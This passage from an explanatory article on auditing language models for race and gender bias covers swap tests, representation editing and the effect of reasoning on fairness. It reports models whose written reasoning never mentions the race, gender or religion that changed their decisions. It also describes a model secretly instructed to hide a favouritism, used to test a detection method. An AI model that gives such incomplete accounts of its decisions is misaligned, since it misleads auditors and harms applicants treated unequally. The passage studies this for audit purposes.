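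When Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description, such as those about valuing "people from all backgrounds", the gaps stayed about the same size. They don't know which other details caused the gaps.

The wording of the job advertisement can also shift results in the other direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when an advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses traits like assertiveness, and that "communal" language partly reversed the effect. An audit should therefore use the prompt and job description that the employer plans to use, and repeat the test when either changes.

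With open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks could go further and edit the representation, much as LEACE does. At each layer they found the direction $u$ that separates the model's average internal values for Black and white people, and did the same for gender. They then moved every representation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

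Some models also favoured anonymous résumés that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over ones that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The edit, computed from separate texts that stated race or suggested it with names, reduced this preference too. This suggests the models were responding partly to race and not only to the colleges' prestige or location.

### When the model reasons before answering

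Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded such models from their study of attributions because most of the attribution fell on the reasoning rather than the original comment. Suppose a model reads a comment about a mosque, writes "this comment is hostile to Muslims" and then answers "toxic". The answer may depend mainly on that sentence. A low attribution on "mosque" wouldn't show that the word was unimportant, because the word may have led the model to write the sentence.

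Substitution still works if the model writes new reasoning for the edited comment. If the auditor changes the comment but keeps the old reasoning, the result leaves out any effect the protected attribute has through the reasoning.

Reading the score becomes harder, however. Let $r$ be one possible piece of reasoning. The probability of "yes" is an average over everything the model might write:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{yes}\mid x, r)$$

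A model is often nearly certain of its answer once it has finished reasoning, so the token probabilities from a single run mostly show which answer that run reached. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60% of runs for one applicant and 55% for an otherwise identical applicant from another group, a true difference of 5 points. If runs are independent, one run for each applicant will give different answers 49% of the time, while two runs for the first applicant will differ 48% of the time.

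Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, measured how reasoning affects swap tests. They turned records about income, criminal reoffending and credit card default into short texts, changed each person's sex or race, and ran three open-weight models with and without reasoning. Across 41,404 pairs, changing the group changed the answer in 688 pairs (1.7%) without reasoning and 3,576 pairs (8.6%) with it. Reasoning removed 620 of the original disagreements and created 3,508 new ones. For the new disagreements, the average difference between the paired texts in the probability of "yes" rose from 0.024 to 0.835.

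Some of the new disagreements may have little to do with race or sex. Pan and colleagues always had the models choose the most probable token, and argue that sampling variation therefore can't explain the excess. Even so, a trivial edit can change a long chain of reasoning. A control edit, such as changing an irrelevant word, would show how often that happens. The group disparities fit this explanation. Reasoning increased them in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, decreased them in four and left one about the same. If reasoning had consistently strengthened a bias against one group, the disparities should mostly have grown.

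Other studies disagree on whether reasoning helps. In Karvonen and Marks's audit, asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the bias caused by Meta's company details, but the bias returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the verdict may increase disparities. In Young and Matthews's audit, reasoning changed the models' general behaviour more than it changed differences between patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning on. An employer or hospital can't assume that an audit with reasoning off applies to the same model with reasoning on.

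### Whether the reasoning mentions the attribute

An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for mentions of race or gender can miss that its decisions depend on them. Karvonen and Marks examined explanations from models whose interview rates differed significantly between groups. They found none that mentioned race or gender as a factor, either through a keyword search or a review by GPT-4o. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent group changed. None of the reasoning acknowledged the candidate's race or gender.

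Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a few applications, proposes attributes that might affect the decision, and writes pairs of applications that differ in one of them. A significant difference between the number of pairs in which only the version with the attribute succeeds and the number in which only the other version does shows that the attribute affects the decision. Such an attribute counts as an *unverbalized bias* if at most 30% of the classifier's reasoning for the pairs with different outcomes cites it.

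In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

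Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found gender biases that the models didn't mention, all favouring women, and racial or ethnic ones, all favouring minorities. They also found biases that a list of identity terms would have missed. Two Gemma models approved loans more often when the application was written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

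The language model that wrote the pairs could change more than one thing at once, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes. To test the whole procedure, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants without mentioning it. The procedure found 85% of these biases.

A model can mention an attribute that didn't affect its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often added that such details were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count these dismissals as mentions, so their procedure would drop an attribute that Grok called irrelevant, whether or not it had changed the outcome. An auditor still has to change the race and run the model again to find out whether race affected the decision.

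In the one direct comparison, training a model to reason didn't make it more open about its biases. On the loan applications, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, had the same number of unverbalized biases as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that wasn't.
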